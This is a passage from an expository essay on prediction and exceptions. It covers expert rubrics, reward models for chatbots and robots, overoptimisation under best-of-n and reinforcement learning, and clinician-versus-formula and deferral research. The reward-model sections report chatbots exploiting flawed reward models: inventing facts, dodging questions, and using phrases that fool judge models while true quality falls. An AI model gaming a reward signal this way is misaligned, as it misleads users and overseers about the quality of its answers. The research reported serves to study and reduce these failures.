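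The researchers obtained the 21 by dropping 209 categories that each appeared in less than 1% of the data, but those rare categories are where one would look for the reasons behind exceptions. The people who made the choices never gave their reasons. When 50 other people tried to explain a sample of the choices, they picked "other reasons" 8% of the time. A few criteria may well account for most preferences, but this is an average, and the same kind of average hides exceptions elsewhere.

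Rubrics written by people can be much better than those written by models. In *RubricBench* (2026), language models that wrote their own rubrics chose the better answer in fewer than 60% of comparisons, even with the best methods. With human rubrics, accuracy reached about 85%. The remaining errors suggest that a model can have good criteria and still apply them badly.

### Reasons that are missing, untrue or incomplete

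Some experts can't say what they are responding to, as Bridgewater's investors found when they tried to write instructions, but they may still be able to comment on particular cases. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) proposes learning a rubric from the comments that experts leave in the margins of documents. A model uses a draft rubric to predict where an expert will comment and what they will say, compares its predictions with the real comments, and revises the rubric. This can recover a criterion that the expert applies regularly, but an exception that occurs once may leave only one comment to learn from.

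A fluent reason may also have had no influence on the decision. GPT-4o's answer was not to buy the flour for $10.01, whichever ethical theory the researchers told it to use. The reason it gave was that the friend might be upset when the theory was based on consequences, and that an instruction must be followed when the theory was based on duty. The human participants chose yes or no before explaining, so some of them may also have come up with their reasons afterwards.

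Developers sometimes have a model write reasons for labels that people gave without explanation. In *RationalRewards* (2026), about 72% of such reasons passed a check of whether they predicted the recorded preference. The check removes reasons that don't fit the label, but it can't tell the person's real reason from another that fits equally well. For the red and blue boxes, "because it is red" would pass. Training on many such reasons could teach a model a shortcut more firmly than training on labels alone.

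A better check is to change the feature named in the reason and ask the expert again. Someone who says one cent doesn't matter should become less willing to buy as the price rises, while someone who says a birthday cake is worth any price should stay willing. If the second person refuses at $11, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

Even a rubric written honestly and carefully can omit the next exception. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) points out that a rubric fixes its criteria in advance, while a creative work may have merits that nobody anticipated. Like the additive model, a rubric that adds up points for separate criteria also cannot represent three cues that matter only together. The weights can be wrong too. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more of the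 score to requirements that a panel considered less essential.

Trying a rubric on real work can reveal some of the gaps. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) compared rubrics people wrote from a task description with rubrics developed while people and AI agents did the task. The second kind caught 17.9% more failures in data visualisation, but about the same share in writing tasks. Examples also seem to help models apply written principles. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) trained models on documents about a charter of rules and tested them on clauses left out of later training. The documents helped less when the researchers replaced examples of models following those clauses with descriptions of the same length.

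Asking an expert why a rule exists can help a model judge cases that the rule's wording does not cover. If the camp bans cannonballs to protect the children's art, a model can infer that they are harmless on a day with no art class. But some exceptions have nothing to do with the rule's purpose. In one of Jin and colleagues' stories, the camp bans cannonballs because of the noise, and a girl wants to jump in because a bee is attacking her. About 70% of people would let her, although neither the rule nor the reason for it mentions such a case.

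## Robot and chatbot reward models when a system optimises for the prediction

The predictors described so far score cases that come from elsewhere, such as patients, legal claims or documents. A reward model predicts human approval, and its scores train or select another system's behaviour. That system produces the cases the reward model scores, and it comes to produce more of whatever scores well, including outputs the reward model overrates.

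### From comparisons to scores

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give each one a mark, so developers usually train chatbot reward models on comparisons. The model gives each output a score R, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives A an 88% chance. The loss for one comparison is:

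loss = −log P(the output the person preferred)

The loss is 0.13 if the preferred output leads by two points, 0.69 if the scores are equal and 2.13 if it trails by two points. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, point out that a person comparing answers may weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety and tone, but the model learns only which answer won. They trained ten language models on a public collection of comparisons from Anthropic. Given only the text, all ten scored below 0.74 on a ranking measure where guessing scores 0.5. With added information, such as each answer's length and toxicity, all ten improved and the best reached 0.84.

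Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, a chatbot writes n answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the scores change the chatbot itself, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, give the usual quantity that training maximises for a prompt x and an answer y:

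R(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the chatbot's current probability of giving that answer, and π₀(y|x) is its probability before this training. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, which measures how far the chatbot has moved from its starting point. A larger β keeps the chatbot closer to that starting point.

### Robots that fail while their scores rise

Robots need reward models too, because it is hard to write a formula that rewards folding a napkin without tearing it. *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) tested three models that score videos of robots at work. ReWind learned from expert demonstrations and artificially made failures. Dopamine is a pretrained vision-language model fine-tuned to estimate progress on a task. GVL prompts a general-purpose model, here GPT-5, to score each frame.

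The test used 723 tasks from RoboArena, a project in which people run robots at several sites and score each attempt from 0 to 100. Each task had two to six attempts. The researchers added up each model's scores over a video. Leaving out ties, they then measured how often the model put two attempts in the same order as the human evaluator, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

On the 427 pick-and-place tasks, the models agreed with the evaluator on 72–77% of pairs. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for turning objects and pouring, and to 52–62% for using tools, a category with only 47 tasks. Only one evaluator scored each set of attempts, so some of the decline may also reflect label noise, if people judge tool use less consistently than picking and placing.

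Individual videos show the problem more clearly. In one, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high scores. In another, a robot spilled some of the nuts it was pouring onto a plate, and the scores from GVL and ReWind kept rising. Both robots seemed to be making progress, and the models had learned to reward that but not to penalise the mistakes that made an evaluator mark the attempt down.

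ReWind's training shows why artificial failures didn't prevent this. For frame t of a successful video with T frames, the target score is t/T, so a frame halfway through should score 0.5. The artificial failures are successful videos with the frames shuffled or otherwise altered, and their target is 0. A model can do well on both kinds of video by checking whether the steps happen in a sensible order. But a robot that spills nuts while pouring performs the steps in the right order. Real failures also develop as a robot responds to its own earlier mistakes, and rearranging a successful video cannot reproduce those responses.

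Artificial examples can work better when they start from real failures. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, began with 1,000 real comparisons between chatbot answers and slightly altered the numerical representations of both the preferred and the rejected answers. The resulting reward models did better than ones trained on extra text that language models had written and labelled. Their theory guarantees that the preference stays roughly the same only when the alterations are small, so the method produces examples similar to known failures and is unlikely to produce new kinds of failure.

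Tian and colleagues also gave GVL examples of failure in its prompt. Written descriptions hardly helped. Adding videos of real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding frame-by-frame scores for those videos raised it by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so they might help less on an unfamiliar task.

The shortage of failures explains ReWind's errors better than GVL's, since GPT-5's pretraining data presumably includes many descriptions and pictures of accidents. Tian and colleagues answer that general pretraining doesn't teach a model how much a person would mark down a particular robot's mistake. They also argue that the models' lack of information about touch, force and sound cannot explain all of the errors, because people can judge these attempts without it.

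### How selection makes a rare error common

Suppose a reward model is right about 999 outputs in 1,000 and wrongly gives the other one the top score, above every good output. If a chatbot writes n independent answers, the chance that best-of-n picks such an error is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

| Answers to choose from | Chance that the chosen answer is an error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
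| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

A predictor with the same error rate that scored 1,000 X-rays would also have a 63% chance of making at least one such mistake. But that mistake would affect one patient in 1,000, whereas with best-of-1,000, 63% of users receive a mistaken answer. In both cases, the predictor would be 99.9% accurate when tested on randomly chosen outputs.

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. If training fully maximises the quantity given earlier, it multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(R/β) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. An error that began as one answer in 1,000 and scores 7β above all the others would make up about 52% of the answers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. The reward model ranks the two common answers correctly but gives the highest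 score to the rarest, which is the least acceptable and begins with a probability of 2%.

The harmful errors in a reward model are high scores for bad outputs that the system can produce. If the model instead underrates one excellent answer in 1,000, best-of-n will usually choose another good one, and the user loses little. The underrated answer is then unlikely to reach anyone who could correct its score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error that is the same for every answer has no effect, because adding a constant leaves the ranking unchanged.

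### What the first scaling experiments found

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect without paying for huge numbers of human judgements. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label comparisons in place of people, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised a chatbot against a small model and treated the large model's score for the result as the true score.

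The true score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. For best-of-n, the true score followed this curve:

true score = d × (a − b × d), where d = √(KL divergence)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better true scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance.

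Ordinary random error would not produce such a fall. If the predicted score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with higher predictions still raises the true score on average, but by less than predicted. If the true score and the noise vary equally, the true score rises on average by half as much as the predicted score. A fall requires errors that behave differently at the extremes, for instance because the highest predicted scores go to kinds of answer that were rare or absent in the training comparisons.

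More comparisons raise the limit slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter model as the human and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as:

gain ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, letting the chatbot diverge further brings no more benefit. If K is large enough, increasing the comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 would raise the gain by only about 25%. The theory behind the formula treats each answer's quality as an independent draw from a normal distribution, which leaves out the systematic errors reward models make on unusual answers.

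### Unusual answers and invented facts

Those errors can be large. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model write up to 512 answers to each problem in three reasoning tests, and a reward model chose one. They also tried subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar answers from the reward model's score. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers, so a large error marks an answer as unusual. The table gives the share of chosen answers that were correct.

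| Test | Reward model, best result for any number of answers | Reward model, 512 answers | Reward model with penalty, 512 answers | Penalty alone, 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BBH-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On the two harder tests, picking the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked best. But the penalty also counts against exceptions, since a correct answer that uses an unusual method is unfamiliar too.

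The true score does not always collapse under reinforcement learning. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained small chatbots with a KL penalty against two reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. Two larger reward models supplied the true score. The true score levelled off while the predicted score kept rising, and by the end 41–66% of the predicted gain did not appear in the true score.

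The two reward models were equally accurate on held-out comparisons (79.8%) but caused opposite failures. When asked about studies, towns and companies that do not exist, chatbots trained against the Qwen model invented details in 97–100% of their answers, up from 83–95% before this training. Training against the Llama model changed behaviour much more. It raised the share of ordinary factual questions left unanswered from 10% to 67% for one chatbot and from 21% to 98% for the other, typically because the chatbot explained how to look up the answer instead of giving it.

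Neither reward model could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The Qwen model gave higher scores to confident details, and the Llama model, after training, gave higher scores to answers that avoided the question. Neither model penalised or rewarded chatbots for agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion, and the chatbots' tendency to do so barely changed. The training prompts rarely contained false premises or unanswerable questions, so the reward models had few comparisons from which to learn how people judge such cases.

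Written criteria do not remove the problem. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a medical chatbot trained on scores from a rubric reached a true score of 31.2% on a different medical test after about 240 training steps. The true score then declined while the rubric score rose to 72%.

### Ensembles and new failures

An ensemble combines several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. If two models each overrate one answer in 1,000 independently, both overrate the same answer only once in a million. A system that scores each of 1,000 answers by the lower of the two ratings and picks the highest would then choose an overrated answer about 0.1% of the time, compared with 63% for a single model. If both models overrate the same answers, the figure stays at 63%.

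*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a chatbot trained on an ensemble of reward models approaches the best achievable result as the ensemble grows, provided its members are unbiased. In practice, reward models tend to share the same flawed preferences. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics using the average judgement of four language models. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the four models' approval rose. The trained model had learned to use phrases and repetitions that led most of the four to judge its answers correct.

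Adding the true answer to 1% of the evaluation prompts largely prevented the collapse when a single model was the judge. These judges were prompted language models, not reward models trained on human comparisons, and mathematics has answers that anyone can check. Wang and colleagues found a related benefit when they replaced the predicted score with the true score in a random share of cases and subtracted a penalty for overrated answers. Checking 20% of answers with a small penalty worked better than checking 2% with a penalty ten times as large.

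Another remedy is to collect new comparisons on the outputs that optimisation produces. Wolf and colleagues did this for four rounds, again using a larger model in place of a human. The gap between predicted and true scores narrowed with each round, although improvements flattened after the third and some over-optimisation remained. Training the reward model on the comparisons from every round worked best. Restarting the chatbot from its original version each time also helped, because one that had learned to exploit the reward model was hard to correct. All the models were small, with at most 410 million parameters in the chatbot and 160 million in the reward model.

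Developers can also search for a reward model's failures before they optimise a system against it. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses a reward model to help generate answers that the model itself scores wrongly, then adds them to its training data. Adding about 5% of such examples made the model more robust to unusual inputs. The search doesn't explain the failures, so a developer still has to work out which ones share a cause.

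### When the exception is a person

A reward model can also fail because its labels come from people who want different things. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, imagines that 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful qualifications. If everyone is consistent, a model given each annotator's identity can predict every choice, but one trained on the pooled comparisons can be right at most 60% of the time, however much data it has.

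Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the pooled model scores direct answers higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. If the answers are otherwise equal, best-of-n sampling then picks a direct one whenever the samples include one. Nearly 100% of the answers are therefore direct, although only 60% of annotators preferred that style, and two users in five keep getting the style they like less.

The preferences of a smaller minority look like label noise. If 3% of annotators consistently prefer qualified answers, a filter for wrong labels may flag their choices and remove them. Asking the same people again would help to distinguish a real preference from random mistakes, because only the preference should recur consistently. The reward model isn't given the annotator's identity, much as the mark sheets may have lacked the committee's personal knowledge.

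Gârbacea argues for models that learn each user's preferences. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) take a similar view of companion chatbots in *Echo-N1*, since a reply that one person finds warm may seem intrusive to another. A language model inferred from each conversation what the user wanted, and the person who had labelled that conversation checked the result. But personalised models could flatter users or reinforce their beliefs. Gârbacea would therefore personalise style and level of detail but keep standards of accuracy and safety the same for everyone.

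The number of labels needed depends on how much the personal models share. Gao and colleagues' reward models barely beat chance when trained on fewer than 2,000 comparisons. If each personal model needed that many, 1,000 users would have to supply two million comparisons, which would take each user nearly 17 hours at 30 seconds per comparison. A shared model with a small personal adjustment needs far fewer. If users differed only in ten yes-or-no preferences, such as formal or casual, ten well-chosen comparisons, answered without mistakes, could identify which of the 1,024 possible combinations a user has.

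Gârbacea cites methods that adapt to a user from a few examples, but does not say how many labels a reliable personal model needs. These methods work best for preferences that affect many answers. A preference that rarely matters will probably not appear in one person's comparisons, so the model would usually have to learn it from other people who share it.

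## Clinicians, formulas and the decision to hand a case back to an expert

One response to exceptions is to let a person overrule the predictor or decide some cases in its place. Psychologists have compared people with formulas since the 1920s. Their results show why overruling a formula is sometimes necessary and why it often makes predictions worse.

### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example in a 1954 book, and Grove and Meehl (1996) retell it in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. A sociologist has a formula that predicts whether people will go to the cinema from facts such as their age and occupation. It gives Professor X an 84% chance of going on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast, which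 would lead anyone to ignore the formula.

A formula fitted to past data could hardly have included the hip cast. Someone studying leisure has no reason to record hip casts, and even if they did, a survey of 2,000 people could easily include nobody in one. Many other facts could also keep someone at home, such as a burst pipe or a sick child. Grove and Meehl point out that such facts can each be rare and still affect a sizeable share of people between them. Together they form a long tail.

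The sociologist needs no earlier cases to know what a hip cast does. Grove and Meehl say overruling the formula is safe here because anyone can check that the cast is there and everyone knows how it affects walking. Most real overrides have neither advantage. A parole board member who senses that a prisoner has changed may be wrong about the change and about whether it will prevent another crime.

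### How often clinicians beat the formula

Grove and Meehl report a comparison of 136 studies in which people and formulas predicted the same things, including diagnoses, parole violations, college grades and business failures. They use "clinician" for anyone who predicts by judgement. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies and the clinicians in 8. The two were about equally accurate in the other 64. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the formula's information and more.

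Grove and Meehl argue that clinicians do not usually improve accuracy by overriding a formula. Clinician and formula are equally accurate on cases where they agree, so any difference in overall accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree. If clinicians were usually right in those cases, they would beat the formula overall, and they rarely do.

But some overrides may still be much better than others. Suppose a clinician and a formula make yes-or-no predictions for 1,000 people:

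| Cases | Number | Formula right | Clinician right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both make the same prediction | 800 | 640 | 640 |
| Clinician sees a clear "broken leg" | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Other disagreements | 180 | 108 | 72 |
| Total | 1,000 | 750 | 730 |

This clinician is right in nine out of ten of the 20 clear broken-leg cases, but is less accurate than the formula overall because the clinician is wrong more often than the formula in the other 180 disagreements. Following the clinician only in the 20 clear cases, and the formula in the rest, would give 766 correct predictions, more than either achieves alone. Grove and Meehl recognise this possibility and advise clinicians to set a high threshold for overruling a formula. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested the idea.

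The 136 studies also can't show how well clinicians handle rare exceptions. A study counted as a win for either clinicians or formulas only if the difference in accuracy was at least about as large as the difference between getting 50% and 60% of predictions right. A clinician who matched the formula on ordinary cases and got every rare exception right would gain far less than that, so the study would count as a tie.

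More direct evidence suggests that experts see too many broken legs. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a trial at the University of Oregon, where the psychology department planned to reject graduate applicants automatically if their grades and test scores were too low. Dawes told the admissions committee that it would see only applicants above the cutoff, then secretly included any applicant below it who seemed to have a special strength that grades and scores didn't reflect. The committee didn't notice, and it rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. Each had a counterpart above the cutoff with a comparable strength. However, the trial didn't test how well the rejected applicants would have done if admitted.

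Showing experts the formula's answer didn't solve the problem in the few tests that Dawes and colleagues found. In one, people guessed which of two baseball players had won an award, knowing that picking the player from the higher-placed team was right 70% of the time. Baseball experts did worse than novices, apparently because they followed this rule less often, and both groups would have done better by always following it.

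Dawes and colleagues also found exceptions in medicine. In two studies from 1989, doctors who had examined the patients made better predictions than a formula. They may have noticed something missing from the formula's inputs, as the examination committee probably did with its student. A later formula did better than doctors' judgement in one of these areas, survival in intensive care, so an expert's advantage can disappear when the formula improves.

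### Why a model can beat the expert it copies

In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested whether a formula could improve on a clinician without learning from any correct answers. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted the psychologist's ratings from those scores. He then compared the ratings and the formulas' predictions with the patients' actual diagnoses of psychosis or neurosis.

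The formulas had an average correlation of 0.31 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the psychologists, and 86% of them beat the psychologist they copied. Grove and Meehl later wrote that every formula beat its psychologist, but in Goldberg's results that was true only in one sample of 200 patients. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to just a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the share that beat their psychologist fell to 72%.

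A tired psychologist might give the same scores a 6 one day and an 8 the next, whereas a formula always gives the same answer. But a formula also drops any valid judgement that it can't express. Goldberg used an equation that separates the two effects:

formula's lead = G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ measures how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnoses, and Rₛ how well a linear formula reproduces the psychologist's ratings. G is the correlation between those two formulas' predictions. C measures whether the psychologist's departures from a linear formula match the departures in the diagnoses. The first term is the gain from consistency, and the second is the loss of valid judgement. Putting Goldberg's published values into the equation gives:

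| | Typical psychologist | Average rating of all 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from consistency | 0.072 | 0.036 |
| Loss of valid judgement | 0.046 | 0.052 |
| Formula's lead | 0.026 | −0.016 |

Averaging 29 ratings had already removed much of the inconsistency, so a formula fitted to the average had less left to remove and did slightly worse than the average itself. Dawes and colleagues write that the part of a judgement outside the linear formula is unrelated to accuracy, but Goldberg's figures show a weak positive relation in six of the seven samples. Some of the judgement the formula left out may have concerned exceptions, but some probably concerned regular patterns that a more flexible model could learn.

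Whether the formula is an improvement depends on what it is meant to predict. A hospital that wants correct diagnoses benefits if a model removes its psychologists' inconsistency. But if the model is meant to predict the experts' own decisions, as with the examination committee, it makes an error every time it treats an exception as an ordinary case.

### The argument about averages

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that formulas win these contests almost by definition, because of how researchers keep score. Suppose each person has recorded data x, and anyone with the same x must get the same prediction p. Let nₓ be the number of people with data x, out of N in total, and let qₓ be the share of them for whom the outcome happens. If S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) are the penalties for predicting p when the outcome does and doesn't happen, then:

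average penalty = sum over all x of (nₓ/N) × [qₓ × S(p, 1) + (1 − qₓ) × S(p, 0)]

The best prediction for each group depends only on qₓ, which is a statistic. Past cases give a good estimate of qₓ if there are enough of them and the future resembles the past. A clinician with the same data can at best match the best prediction.

This argument doesn't cover the broken leg, because x doesn't include the cast. Adding it to x would put the professor in a new group, for which the sociologist probably has no past cases. Meehl accepted that a clinician might notice such things, but he replied that someone should count how often the clinician is right when claiming that a case is different, and ignore the claims if the formula does better.

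Recht objects that this still judges by averages, while the people affected care more about their own case. Doctors and judges may also consider benefits that the score leaves out. Meehl's reply is strong when everyone agrees on the outcome and can observe it later, as with a diagnosis. It is much weaker for the examination committee, since no later outcome settles who deserved to pass.

### When the cost of an error exceeds the cost of review

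A predictor can also keep the cases it will probably get right and return the rest to an expert. This is called the reject option. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a 1957 paper on character recognition by C. K. Chow as early work on it. Chow's rule returns a case when:

probability of error × cost of an error > cost of review

Suppose an error costs $1,000 and a review costs $50. The predictor should then return any case with more than a 5% chance of error. For 1,000 cases at three levels of confidence, the rule gives:

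| Predictor's confidence | Cases | Expected cost of error per case | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 900 | $10 | Keep |
| 90% | 80 | $100 | Return |
| 60% | 20 | $400 | Return |

Keeping every case would cost $25,000 in expected errors, and reviewing every case would cost $50,000. Chow's rule would cost $14,000, made up of $9,000 for errors in the first row and $5,000 for 100 reviews.

This assumes that the expert is always right. If the expert gets 6% of the returned cases wrong, those errors add $60 to the cost of each review, bringing it to $110. The predictor should then keep the 80 cases in the second row and return only the last 20.

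Handing cases back to an expert makes a predictor look more accurate, because the hard cases no longer count against it. For the same reason, Grove and Meehl excluded comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict but the formula could not. A hospital should therefore compare the accuracy of the predictor and the experts on only the cases that were not handed back.

### Confident mistakes and unusual inputs

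Even if the confidence figures in the table are right on average, the model will get about nine of the 900 cases in the first row wrong. All nine could be exceptions, and Chow's rule would hand none of them back to an expert. Reviewing all 900 cases to find them would cost $45,000 and prevent only $9,000 worth of errors.

Better confidence figures would not help when the deciding fact is missing from the input, as the broken leg is. Many classifiers also become more confident as cases get further from the boundary between classes, so confidence can be high because a case is strange. The student who passed with a 2 was far from the pass-fail boundary, so a classifier could have been confident and wrong.

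Another check measures how closely an input resembles the training cases, regardless of the prediction. It can use the distance to the nearest training case or the error of a second network trained on typical cases, as Yu and colleagues did with reward models. Either check could have sent the case of the student with the 2 back to an expert.

Neither would have returned the case of Professor X, whose recorded age and occupation are ordinary. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are exceptions, and only 30 of those look unusual. If the check returns the 200 least typical cases, including those 30, experts will find nothing wrong with 170 of them, and the check will miss the other 70 exceptions. At the prices above, the check is still worth doing, because $10,000 of reviews prevents $30,000 of errors. But a developer who tested it only on strange-looking inputs would greatly overestimate how many exceptions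 it catches.

### Learning where the expert is likely to be right

Chow's rule uses only the predictor's chance of error. Learning to defer also estimates the expert's. In the basic version that Mou and colleagues describe, the system returns a case with input x when:

P(expert is right, given x) ≥ P(predictor's best answer is right, given x)

If the predictor is 70% likely to be right and the expert 60%, the system keeps the case even though the predictor's confidence is low. If the figures are 90% and 97%, it hands the case back to the expert.

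A common way to train such a system is to give a classifier one extra output, for deferral. All the outputs become shares that add up to 1, and the loss for each training case is:

loss = −log(share for the correct class) − e × log(share for deferral)

Here e is 1 if the expert got that case right and 0 if not. Training therefore raises the deferral share on the kinds of case the expert tends to get right, while the first term raises the share for the correct class. At test time, the system hands a case back to the expert if deferral has the largest share.

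To train a rule for handing cases back to an expert, each training case needs both the expert's answer and the correct one. If the expert's answer is treated as the correct one, the expert is always right, and the rule hands back every case unless each review carries a penalty.

Exceptions remain difficult because the system's estimate of the expert's accuracy is also an average over similar inputs. An expert who can see when a professor has a broken leg will be slightly more accurate than the formula at predicting what professors do on Fridays. The system can learn to hand all the Friday cases back to the expert or none of them, but it can't pick out the Friday when the professor has a broken leg.

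### Deferral in breast screening and X-ray reading

CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) announced in July 2023, is an early medical example. It uses the output of an existing diagnostic model to decide whether to rely on that model or defer to clinicians. According to *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians*, which seems to describe an earlier version of CoDoC, training the deferral model requires the diagnostic model's predictions on a separate set of images, clinicians' diagnoses of the same images, and the true disease labels.

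The researchers tested CoDoC on a large set of past mammograms from the UK, where two readers examine each one and a third settles disagreements. Compared with that procedure, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% without increasing the share of cancers missed. The test used old cases, so it could not show how radiologists would behave if they saw only the cases the system handed back.

Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a prospective study of real screening, which followed patients as they came in. An AI system cleared the mammograms it considered low-risk, and radiologists read only the remaining third. The cancer detection rate rose by 15%, and the share of women called back for more tests rose by nearly as much. These figures don't count any cancers in the mammograms that no radiologist read. Those would be the AI's confident mistakes,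 and finding them requires following the cleared women long enough for missed cancers to come to light.

The expert's accuracy can also change during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of cancer-free mammograms read correctly fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built two deferral systems that account for such changes. One has a separate deferral output for each point in a working session. The other keeps a running record of whether the expert was right on earlier returned cases.

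They tested both on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired over each working day and partly recovered after breaks. They took the pattern from a fatigue study and exaggerated it to make the methods easier to compare. The score is the chance of ranking an X-ray with a finding above one without it, averaged over 14 findings.

| Deferral system | General patients | Emergency patients |
|---|---|---|
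| Ignores time | 0.792 | 0.774 |
| Separate output for each point in the session | 0.837 | 0.807 |
| Memory of the expert's results | 0.836 | 0.806 |

In another experiment, on sorting photographs, Mou and colleagues replayed 200 real answers from each of three people whose accuracy had changed as they worked. The system with a memory did better than the one that ignored time, by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, although the smallest gain could be due to chance.

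The simulated radiologist's accuracy depended only on the time, so the X-ray test can't show whether the systems would identify cases that need an expert's knowledge. The systems could even increase errors on some exceptions, because they return fewer cases as the expert tires. Late in the day, an exception that the predictor confidently misreads is therefore more likely to stay with the predictor. Mou and colleagues also warn that a system that rarely returns cases can't detect when the expert has recovered.

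### Cases that no available model can tell apart

Deferral helps only if the expert knows something that the model doesn't. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look for this by grouping cases that a whole class of models can't tell apart. Within such a group, every model f in the class has almost no relation to the outcome y:

|covariance of f(x) and y| ≤ α

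Here α is a small number. If an expert's predictions are related to the outcome within the group, the expert adds something that none of those models can. Alur, Raghavan and Shah prove that a simple linear formula using only the expert's prediction then satisfies, in that group:

squared error with the expert ≤ squared error of any model − 4 × (expert's covariance with y)² + 2α

They tried this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight models from a public competition. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of a lung. The majority opinion of five radiologists served as the correct answer, and the models were compared with three other radiologists. Overall, the models and those three radiologists were about equally accurate.

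On 148 of the X-rays, all eight models predicted atelectasis. The published rates imply that 106 of these patients had it and 42 did not:

| | Correct among the 106 with atelectasis | Correct among the 42 without | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight models | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

Eight models gave the same wrong answer for 42 patients. A system that sent cases for review only when the models' answers differed would have sent none of these. The models had trained on the same collection of X-rays, so they may have learned the same mistakes.

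Alur and colleagues emphasise that the radiologists recognised many of the negative cases. But replacing the models' answers with the first radiologist's would remove 18 false alarms and add 17 missed cases, which would do more harm than good if a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Using the second radiologist's answers would add more errors than it removed.

The first radiologist's opinion is still informative. Atelectasis was present in 79% of the patients the radiologist called positive and 49% of those the radiologist called negative, compared with 72% of all 148 patients. A hospital could use the radiologist's opinion to decide who needs another test, without letting it overrule the models. Some of the benefit may reflect habits that radiologists share, since other radiologists supplied the correct answers.

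People can add information even when they are less accurate than the model. In a second experiment, people looked at photographs of teams that had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each team had succeeded. The best group of people was right 67.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for a model using 33 features of the photographs. But among photographs that the model scored about the same, people's guesses were still related to the results. Adding their guesses to the model as an input could therefore have raised accuracy, even though replacing the model with people would have lowered it. If an expert's opinion is unrelated to the outcome within a group of cases that the model scores about the same, the method of Alur and colleagues gives it no weight, since letting that expert overrule the model would only add noise.

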